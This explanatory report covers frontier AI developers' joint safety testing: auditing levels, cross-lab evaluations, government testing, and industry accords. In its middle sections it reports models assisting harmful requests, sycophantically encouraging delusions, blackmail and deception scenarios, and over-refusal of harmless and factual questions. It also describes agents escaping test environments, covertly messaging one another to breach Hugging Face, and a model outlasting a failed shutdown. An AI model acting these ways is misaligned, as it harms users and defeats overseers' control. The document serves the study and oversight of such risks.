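# Why mission-driven and commercial organisations do or do not commit to joint safety testing

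## What is joint safety testing, and what does committing to it mean?

Joint safety testing is any arrangement in which several organisations accept safety evaluation by each other, by a shared outside body or against a shared standard. Nuclear operators review one another's plants, and groups of clothing brands have paid for common inspectors to visit their suppliers' factories. Developers of frontier artificial intelligence (AI), meaning models at or near the most capable level, took up the practice more recently. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both let outsiders test their models. But developers differ widely in which testers they admit, what they show them and what they let them publish. Explaining those differences requires knowing what a test consists of and what an organisation gives up when it promises to accept one.

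### Testing a model and verifying a claim

Researchers typically test an AI model for safety by giving it questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone hack into a company. Others look for bad conduct, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for.

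The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, two government bodies, ran tests of the first sort on OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved 45% of the US institute's 40 public cybersecurity challenges, while the best of the older models used for comparison solved 35%. The ranking was reversed on the UK institute's own set of 47 challenges, where o1 solved 36% of the "apprentice"-level tasks and the best comparison model solved 46%. The testers had to work around faults in how o1 handled software tools, and they called their findings preliminary. Such results show what a model did on certain tasks under certain conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from them about other settings.

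Checking a company's claims is a separate task. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reserve the term *verification* for confirming that a specific claim or commitment is true. Suppose a developer says it releases no model until a safety committee has approved the test results. Someone who only queries the model cannot tell whether the committee met. A verifier reads the committee's records for a particular release, interviews the people who made the decision, and repeats some of the tests to see whether they produce the reported scores.

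A claim can be verified only if it is precise enough to be false, and AI developers rarely make claims that precise. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is ahead of the science, because companies do not make standard claims about risk and nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might undermine human control. Brundage and colleagues concede much of this, reporting that outsiders currently seldom verify anything, partly because the companies' claims are too vague to check.

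### The case for outside testers

Developers test their own models, usually with more staff, computing power and time than any outsider has. Brundage and colleagues doubt that this is enough. People who have built a system together tend to share blind spots, and an outsider with different expertise may look for failures the team did not imagine. The US and UK institutes, for example, found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed. Developers also have a conflict of interest, because they judge whether a model is safe to release and profit from releasing it early. Their safety staff may be pressured to narrow their tests or approve a model too soon.

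Their most vivid example comes from aviation. The US regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX airliner. In internal surveys, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

Full publication cannot replace inspection, because companies cannot publish everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, has commercial value. An evaluator can read this unpublished material and publish a reasoned conclusion about it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar position under the motto "trust but verify". It pairs public disclosure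 with independent checks on safety claims, and favours legal protection for the evaluators who carry them out.

Developers may gain as well. Customers and insurers cannot easily tell a careful company from a careless one, so the careless company can make the same claims while spending less on precautions. A credible audit would let customers and insurers see the difference.

Most of this case rests on analogy with older industries. *Frontier AI Auditing* also has several authors who work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which stand to gain from more demand for that work. Outside auditors fail too, as the paper acknowledges, and an outside tester helps only if it can afford to report bad news. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

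### How much an audit can establish

The words "independently tested" can describe two weeks of queries or years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how little the auditor has to take on trust. The level describes confidence in the finding, not whether it is favourable, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

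| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model through an ordinary software connection, plus some internal information about it | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Part of the model's inner workings, internal safety documents, staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample; secret training of other models; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
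| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full, and any system, process or decision the auditor asks about | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

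The paper attaches "very high uncertainty" to the costs. The most important difference between the levels is whether the auditor trusts the company not to lie actively. Up to AAL-2, the auditor does, but can still catch carelessness and selective reporting of flattering results. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor no longer makes that assumption. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, its authors thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 was infeasible.

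They count a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, among the first AAL-1 audits. METR reviewed a pilot risk report that Anthropic wrote in 2025. It lists the non-public evidence it received: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees.

### Five arrangements

Joint testing of frontier AI takes five main forms.

- Rivals test each other's products. OpenAI and Anthropic have each assessed the safety of the other's models.
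- A shared third-party evaluator tests the products of several competitors. METR has examined models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.
- A government body tests a product before release, as the US and UK institutes did with o1.
- An industry standards body writes rules that its members apply to themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has issued an initial statement of best practices.
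- Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Six METR staff have had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic since October 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

A rival company that tests a model knows the technology well but gets to see a competitor's product. A shared evaluator can compare companies but might also pass information between them. Governments can call on experts whom nobody else employs. The US institute, for example, had help from the National Security Agency when it tested o1. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can recruit and keep enough specialists, and prefer private auditors under public supervision. A standards body may set the criteria for testing without doing any testing itself.

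The argument for embedding evaluators is that tests of a finished model come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose well before the final version that outsiders usually see. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every in-house use of a model, and evaluators cannot learn about those by querying the model. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself.

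UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic likened the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. But Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR, whereas an AAL-3 auditor would see it.

### What a commitment contains

An organisation commits to joint safety testing when it promises to be tested and would lose something by breaking that promise. Six features show how much it has promised, and they apply to hospitals and clothing brands as well as AI developers.

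Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, and Reuters reports that this troubles experts. A regulator or a common body could assign the reviewers instead. Testers' access also varies, from the finished product to internal records and staff. Brundage and colleagues report that at the end of 2025, most evaluators of frontier AI had no more access than an ordinary user.

Who pays for a test matters because the tester may soften its report to keep a client. Anthropic funds the evaluation by Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Testers would depend less on the companies they test if insurers or an industry-wide levy paid them, but Brundage and colleagues found too little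 evidence to recommend any one funding model.

A developer may have the right to block an evaluator's whole report, or only to redact specified information before publication. Anthropic uses both arrangements. Evaluators with the least access need its approval to publish. Those with deeper access can publish without approval, but Anthropic may redact their reports, and they may dispute the redactions in public.

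The remaining features are what happens after a failed test and how easily a member can leave. Under a voluntary scheme, an AI developer decides for itself how to respond to a bad result, for example by adding safeguards or postponing the release. Leaving a voluntary scheme can still have legal consequences. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and it requires independent external evaluation where signatories can find qualified assessors. Companies that sign gain a legal presumption that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and a company that withdrew would have to show compliance in some other way. The accord on outside auditors that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary, but a signatory could abandon it without legal penalty.

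Access, payment and publication affect whether a test can find a fault and whether anyone outside will hear of it. Consequences and exit determine whether the organisation can ignore the result. Four things that sound alike therefore do not always occur together. An organisation *signs* when it puts its name to a text. It *takes part* when it admits a tester, perhaps only once. It *complies* when it does what the terms require, and the promise *binds* it when it would lose something it values by stopping. Researchers who study organisations call it *decoupling* when an organisation publicly adopts a policy without changing its daily practice.

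Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, sign the same commitment to have independent experts assess their most capable models before release. Alder chooses and pays a consultancy that also resells Alder's products. The consultancy gets two weeks with the finished model and needs Alder's approval for its report. Alder may release the model on the planned date whatever the consultancy finds, and may end the contract at any time. Birch accepts an evaluator that an industry body assigns and funds from a levy on all members. The evaluator has six months of access to Birch's internal records and staff and publishes its own report, from which Birch may remove only trade secrets. If the model fails a test, Birch cannot release it until it passes another, and Birch would lose its insurance cover if it left the scheme.

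Alder and Birch have both signed and take part in joint testing, but only Birch has bound itself. Alder may still have the cleaner record, because its terms demand so little that it never breaches them, while Birch publicly fails a test in its first year. Counting signatures would therefore treat the two companies as equals, and counting failures would rank Alder higher.

Real promises can differ in a similar way. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access in September, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that these agreements plausibly satisfied the White House accord but fell short of Altman's pledge.

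### The legal forms

Five legal forms are common among the organisations that face this choice. An ordinary company, such as Meta, belongs to its shareholders, and its directors run it mainly for the shareholders' benefit. A public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, may also pay profits to shareholders, but its directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. Nonprofits, such as METR and many American hospitals, may earn a surplus but may not distribute it to owners. Economists link this restriction to trust where buyers cannot judge quality for themselves.

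In a foundation-controlled company, a foundation holds enough votes to decide who runs the business, even if other investors own most of the shares. The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk is a long-standing example. A public body belongs to government or works under its direction, and answers to political authority. Examples include the UK institute that tested o1 and the Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs nuclear power stations in the United States.

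Organisations can combine these forms. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's operating business, which is itself a public benefit corporation. Hybrid organisations, which pursue both a social mission and a commercial return, can take several forms, so calling an organisation a hybrid does not specify who can overrule whom. Brundage and colleagues observe that for-profit companies are the most common type of frontier AI developer. Any comparison of companies with nonprofits and public bodies therefore has to rely on industries where all three do the same work.

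## Which frontier AI developers have agreed to what?

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published what they found. By early December 2026, five developers had agreed to let the US government test their models before release, and six technology companies had promised the White House they would hire outside auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic had also agreed to open some of their internal systems to outside evaluators.

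### Rivals test each other

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exchange, which took place in June and early July 2025. Anthropic tested the OpenAI models GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI (2025) reports the other half, in which it tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

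All six models were already public. The testers accessed them through an application programming interface (API), the software connection that any paying developer can use. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters that sit outside its models, because they would have blocked the tests. The results therefore describe the models alone, and someone using ChatGPT might have encountered further safeguards.

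Anthropic had one copy of Claude play the user in long simulated conversations and another score the transcripts. To measure misuse, it averaged the scores from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack or building a bomb, and a direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were the most cautious. But o3 did no better than the Claude models in a second test, in which an automated investigator questioned each model in 50 sessions without a prepared scenario.

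The companies also tested for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Every model except o3 struggled with it to some degree. In the worst cases, a model first advised a simulated user with apparent delusions to seek help, then encouraged the delusions a few turns later. This happened most often with GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published scores for sycophancy and misuse but not failure rates. Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores mean little because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts.

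Each company found the other's models too ready to refuse, though in different situations. In Anthropic's tests, o3 refused harmless requests in about 4% of transcripts, often ones involving cybersecurity, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so in less than 1%. In OpenAI's tests, which did not allow web search, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of factual questions.

OpenAI designed these questions to provoke hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. On one set of short questions, both Claude models refused a third of those about history. Sonnet refused 81% of those about music and got only a quarter of the rest right. OpenAI's models nearly always answered, so they gave more correct answers and also more false ones. The ratio of correct to incorrect answers was roughly the same for o3 and the two Claude models, so which of them looks safer depends on how much worse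 a false answer is than no answer. With web access, all the models did extremely well on such questions.

OpenAI also tested the models in 13 simulated situations designed to elicit deception, such as an impossible programming task that a model could falsely claim to have finished. It ran each situation 100 times and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

A company that tests its rival has a reason to make the rival look bad, but there is some evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic resisted this when they tested each other's models. The Claude models scored slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at withstanding attempts to trick them into giving forbidden answers. OpenAI's staff read many of the transcripts and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automated grader. Anthropic reported that, overall, o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well as its own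 models.

Unfamiliarity was a bigger problem than bias. Anthropic ran most of its tests through software it had built for Claude, and as a result GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of transcripts. Anthropic also had to alter its fictional scenarios in which a model could resort to blackmail before it could test o3 and o4-mini on them, so their blackmail rates (9% and 1%) cannot be compared with those of the other models. Neither company claimed that its results supported a precise ranking.

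In the exercise, Anthropic could not test GPT-5, which was not yet available, or o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, which Anthropic's software did not support. It also could not read the private reasoning of the models it did test. Neither company examined the other's unreleased models or checked how the other decides whether a model is safe to release. Both reported that newer models had improved on some of the faults, but each based this on tests of its own models.

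### A second exchange that nobody signed

OpenAI and Anthropic took part in joint safety testing once, and neither promised to do it again. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought publishing the tests for anyone to use would reach more developers. OpenAI was keener on direct collaboration and suggested that standard testing software would make later rounds easier.

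Relations between the companies were also poor. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier in the month of publication, after OpenAI's programmers allegedly broke Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. The companies had finished testing by then, but the dispute shows why a developer might hesitate to give a rival freer access.

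Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describes a legally binding agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed, under which each would get API access to the other's commercial models and would not keep data from the tests. A binding contract would have gone further than the 2025 exercise, but it would have covered the same kind of models, those already on sale.

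Reports conflict on what happened to this deal. Mint described the talks as under way in September 2026, and *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) also described continuing negotiations with no completed agreement. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan relied on a podcast's summary of other reporting, which is weak evidence. But the original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, also places the near-deal in the past, apparently before that year's run of security incidents. The talks had most likely failed by the time most people heard of them. No signed agreement has come to light since.

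The idea attracted support anyway. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). That would go further than the 2025 exercise or the failed deal, because testers could report a problem while the developer could still withhold the model. Ehsan quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, praising the idea too. Neither xAI nor Microsoft has announced such an exchange.

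### Governments test before release

Government testers have had earlier access to models than rival developers have. The US and UK institutes, for instance, gave OpenAI their findings on o1 before its release. They tested o1's abilities in hacking, biological research and AI development. NIST reports that o1 mostly performed about as well as older models. The UK institute withheld its biological findings from the public.

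The US institute made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept the agreements. In 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Microsoft signed a similar agreement with the UK institute.

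CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet public. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safety guardrails so it could look for threats to national security. This is deeper access than OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other in 2025. But CAISI's interests are narrower than theirs, since an agency checking whether models can help with cyberattacks or weapons may pay little attention to sycophancy.

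These agreements are voluntary, but developers may find them hard to refuse. The US government is a large customer as well as a tester. A week before the new agreements, the Pentagon announced deals with seven AI companies to use their systems on classified networks. It left out Anthropic, with which it was in dispute over limits on military use. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) was describing a proposed licensing law as, in effect, a formal version of the administration's existing approach. If this is right, a developer that declined testing might have struggled to release its model.

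### Codes and associations

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 organisations accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the broadest promise developers have made and one of the loosest. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, the French developer Mistral, the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a government-funded research centre in Abu Dhabi. They promised to assess the risks of their most capable models and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". They did not have to give any particular evaluator access, which may explain why such different organisations all agreed.

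Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members work together on safety research and good practice, but joining does not commit a developer to being tested.

The European Union's code of practice comes closer to requiring tests because its safety chapter contains the rule on external evaluation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code in summer 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to other parts, especially those on copyright. Meta refused to sign it, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

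Whether a company signed the code does not reliably show its view of outside testing, because the code combines safety with copyright and transparency. A company may accept one part and dislike another, as xAI did. Companies may also sign mainly to be presumed compliant with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

In December 2026, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the AI chipmaker Nvidia accepted a newer, less demanding text, the ten Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, traces the principles to a meeting that King Charles III held in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that organises conferences, drafted them. They commit developers to a "human-centred approach" to AI, which a company could sincerely adopt without ever letting outsiders test its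 models.

### The Hugging Face breach and the September pledges

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test of their hacking skills. METR later investigated and reported that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they had found a way to exchange messages.

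Fladgate reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all later confirmed that agents had escaped from their test environments. In September, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government health statistics website in June. On 20 September an automatic shutdown mechanism failed, and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

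In mid-September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the Hugging Face breach when he called for developers to slow AI progress. He proposed permanent access to developers for evaluators, common safety standards among the leading companies, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Anthropic could carry out only the first on its own, and pledged to do so. The second would require competitors to cooperate, and Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust exemption to allow it.

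Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the pledge on evaluators, Mint reports. Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that developers already had enough reason to be careful. The pledge on evaluators was more demanding than an endorsement, because outsiders could see whether the companies kept it.

Both companies then took steps to do so. METR's staff moved into Anthropic in October, and the four assessors that OpenAI chose in November were METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study how AI models behave. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each would do:

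- Apollo Research would examine selected models, some of them unreleased, for signs that they could secretly work against their developer. It would also assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR would carry out two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. One would cover the model's behaviour and the other OpenAI's monitoring of it.
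- Transluce would look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI applies to its models late in training.
- Goodfire would analyse models while they were still in training. It would publish findings, but mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers.

These plans cover several things that the 2025 exercise did not, including unreleased models and a company's own monitoring. But METR's work on monitoring resembles an audit, while much of Goodfire's resembles technical help for the company.

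### The White House Accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, which extended to the other four a promise of outside scrutiny that OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. Microsoft did not sign. SpaceX has absorbed xAI's operations into its own AI division and now represents xAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

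On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies to agree on dates. CNA reports four of them.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including monitoring to stop models from accessing other systems in unexpected ways |
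| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance |

The dates make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word. On 1 January, for example, anyone can ask whether Meta has hired an auditor. It will be harder to tell whether the auditor can do the job, because the announced milestones do not specify how much it must see or whether it may publish its findings. The wording on board committees is weaker still, because a company need only "aim" to hold a meeting and so can miss the date without breaking its promise. No deadline had passed by early December, so nobody could yet say which companies had complied.

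The Accord may change little for OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had outside evaluators. It could matter more for Meta, which had refused the EU code a year earlier but has now agreed to hire an external auditor. Meta may have accepted the Accord because it is less demanding and carries no legal penalty, or because an American company has more to fear from displeasing the White House than from declining an optional European code.

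### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The auditors will need standards to audit against, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been working on a common body that could write them. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the companies had been cooperating on safety for several weeks.

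Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body they tentatively call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Certification could be the most important function, because without it, a developer can hire an undemanding auditor.

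The three AI companies' body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA, and most brokers must belong to FINRA to do business with the public. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight for their body too. Stan reports that this version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The companies then decided to go ahead without the government, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A developer that disliked the body's standards could presumably stay out.

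The authority is still only planned. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and were still considering candidates for chief executive, according to the September reports. They had not decided which developers besides the founders would belong, or explained how the authority would punish a member that broke the rules. Without those details, it is impossible to say whether joining would require a company to follow the standards or only let it help write them.

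### Incidents, political pressure or earlier plans?

Several of these arrangements began before the Hugging Face breach in July. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing in 2024 and tested each other's models in 2025, and their failed talks on a second exchange apparently also preceded the breach. The 2026 agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI fulfilled a pledge that the Trump administration had made in July 2025. Alarm may also have contributed to these agreements, since Reuters notes that officials were increasingly worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's new Mythos model when the three companies agreed. No accident on the scale of the Hugging Face breach had occurred by then.

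The promises of deeper access came later. Amodei named the breach as one of his reasons, along with the growing role of AI in building its own successors. Within about two months, both Anthropic and OpenAI had made agreements with embedded or other outside evaluators. The breach probably sped up a change that had already begun at Anthropic, since METR had reviewed some of the company's unpublished evidence in 2025.

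Political pressure is easier to see in the Accord. Fladgate reports that President Trump and the Speaker of the House of Representatives called AI leaders to the White House after OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns. That same month, Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax". The incident may therefore have mattered mainly because it created a political problem that the companies and the president could both ease by signing an agreement.

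OpenAI's agreements in November show how hard it is to separate these causes. OpenAI announced them within days of a lawsuit in which California's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents of lost control. ITPro concluded that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act, but the company said only that the assessments "also support" its commitments under the Accord. Altman had promised the access in September, before both the Accord and the lawsuit, and OpenAI is unlikely to have negotiated with four evaluators in a few days. The lawsuit might have affected when OpenAI announced the agreements, but it cannot have been the original reason for them.

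Developers may also have wanted to act before governments made testing compulsory. On 10 November, Australia announced that it would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation of their models. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government released its review of the OpenAI agent's intrusion on the same day. This is a fairly clear case of an incident leading to a proposed law. In the United States, Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills that would have a new regulator evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

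Congress had passed none of the three by early December. Some states have moved faster. Tam, in *United States*, reports that Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. A developer that expects such a law has reason to build a record of voluntary testing first, either to influence the rules or to argue that they are unnecessary. A developer that simply thinks testing is useful has reason to do the same, so the agreements would not show which motive led to them.

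### The record by developer

The table shows what nine developers had agreed to as of early December 2026. All nine accepted the Seoul commitments, so the table leaves those out. A dash means no agreement is publicly known, though private ones may exist.

| Developer | Legal form | Government testing before release | EU safety chapter | White House Accord | Other arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
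| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation | US, since 2024; UK, for o1 | Signed | Signed | 2025 exchange; four outside evaluators; planned authority |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | US, since 2024 | Signed | Signed | 2025 exchange; embedded METR staff; planned authority |
| Google | Part of an ordinary listed company | US, since 2026 | Signed | Signed | Planned authority; Frontier Model Forum |
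| Meta | Ordinary listed company | – | Refused | Signed | Frontier Model Forum |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary company | US, since 2026 | Signed | Signed through SpaceX | – |
| Microsoft | Ordinary listed company | US and UK, since 2026 | Signed | Did not sign | Frontier Model Forum |
| Mistral | Ordinary company | – | Signed | – | – |
| Zhipu AI | Ordinary company | – | – | – | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Public body | – | – | – | – |

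OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers with a public purpose written into their legal form, have the longest lists of commitments. They are also the only two in the table known to have promised outside evaluators something close to an employee's access. Their legal form may explain their willingness, since two developers picked at random from the nine would have only a 1 in 36 chance of being this pair.

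That calculation wrongly treats the two decisions as independent. Altman promised to match Anthropic, so OpenAI may have just copied Anthropic's decision. The companies also share a legal form and, because former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, some ideas about risk. Both sell some of the most capable models, operate under the same government, and have had agents escape from tests. Any of these similarities could explain their agreements equally well.

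The Technology Innovation Institute, a public body, shares the shortest record in the table with Zhipu AI, but its models are also less capable than those of the leading American companies. Governments and evaluators may have been less interested in testing them. Location also matters, because a French, Chinese or Emirati developer had little reason to sign an accord at the White House. A dash in that column is therefore almost no evidence of a developer's attitude to testing.

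A developer's legal form does not by itself determine what it agrees to. Google and Meta are both part of ordinary listed companies that earn most of their money from advertising, but Google signed the EU code and agreed to government testing, while Meta refused to sign the code and has no known agreement with CAISI. Nine developers are too few to show how much legal form matters.

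## How do companies, nonprofits and public bodies define value?

An organisation's legal form could still affect what it gains or loses from a test. Shareholders in a hospital company want a return on their investment, donors to a nonprofit hospital want patients treated well, and the politicians who fund a public hospital answer to voters for its cost and mistakes. A critical safety report would worry each group for a different reason.

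Mark Moore, a specialist in public management at Harvard, asks how managers can tell whether their work is worth doing when nobody buys it. Economists following Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar, ask why people might trust a nonprofit more than a company. Neither Moore nor these economists were trying to explain safety testing, so we can only infer how their arguments apply to it.

### What money can and cannot measure

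Moore compared companies, nonprofits and public bodies in *Managing for Value* (2000). He made the argument about nonprofits in *The Public Value Scorecard* (2003) and, with Sanjeev Khagram, about government agencies in *On Creating Public Value* (2004).

When someone buys a car, the payment helps cover the manufacturer's costs and shows that the buyer thought the car worth the price. Whatever remains after costs is the profit shareholders hoped for when they invested. Money is therefore a company's source of funds, its measure of success and its aim. Under Robert Kaplan's Balanced Scorecard, to which Moore was replying, managers also monitor customer loyalty, internal operations and staff learning. But a company monitors loyalty because loyal customers will be profitable later, so its aim is still financial.

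Sales measure what a product is worth to its buyers but leave out harm to anyone else. An AI developer could earn large profits from a model that helps criminals attack people who never bought it, unless courts, insurers or regulators make the developer pay for the damage.

A nonprofit needs money to stay open, but a food charity's surplus at the end of the year doesn't show whether it fed people well. A nonprofit's funders are often not the people it serves, and the two groups may want different things. Moore gives the example of drug treatment, which funders support partly to reduce crime. A clinic could be popular with its patients and still disappoint the government that pays for it if crime doesn't fall.

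Public bodies usually get their money from a legislature rather than from sales. Moore and Khagram argue that their managers are normally in the position of a car manufacturer who knows all his costs but has no information about prices or sales. He could ask drivers whether they liked the cars and engineers whether the cars were well made, but he still could not tell whether the cars were worth more than they cost to build.

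The people who authorise public spending also disagree about what it is for. Some legislators want a welfare programme to cost as little as possible, while others care most about excluding ineligible claimants, protecting claimants' dignity or giving children a secure home. Shareholders who dislike a company's direction can sell their shares, but legislators have no equivalent option, so they complain and demand far more information than shareholders do.

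These contrasts depend on who pays as well as on legal form. The Tennessee Valley Authority sells electricity and many nonprofit hospitals sell treatment, so both have some of the information that Moore's public manager lacks.

### The triangle and the scorecard

Moore replaces the profit figure with a "strategic triangle" of three questions that managers should answer before committing to a plan. What valuable result will the organisation produce? Who will give it *legitimacy and support*, meaning permission, money and goodwill? Does it have the *operational capacity* to produce the result, alone or with partners? A charity that wants to immunise children in Delhi, for instance, has to show that immunisation improves their health, find donors and official approval, and get nurses and vaccines to the right places.

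The Public Value Scorecard turns these questions into measures. Moore designed it for nonprofits, but the two later papers together suggest what each kind of organisation would count as success.

| | Company | Nonprofit | Public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Profit over the long run | People helped and social conditions changed, as the mission describes | Results that elected representatives chose to fund, some of them in conflict |
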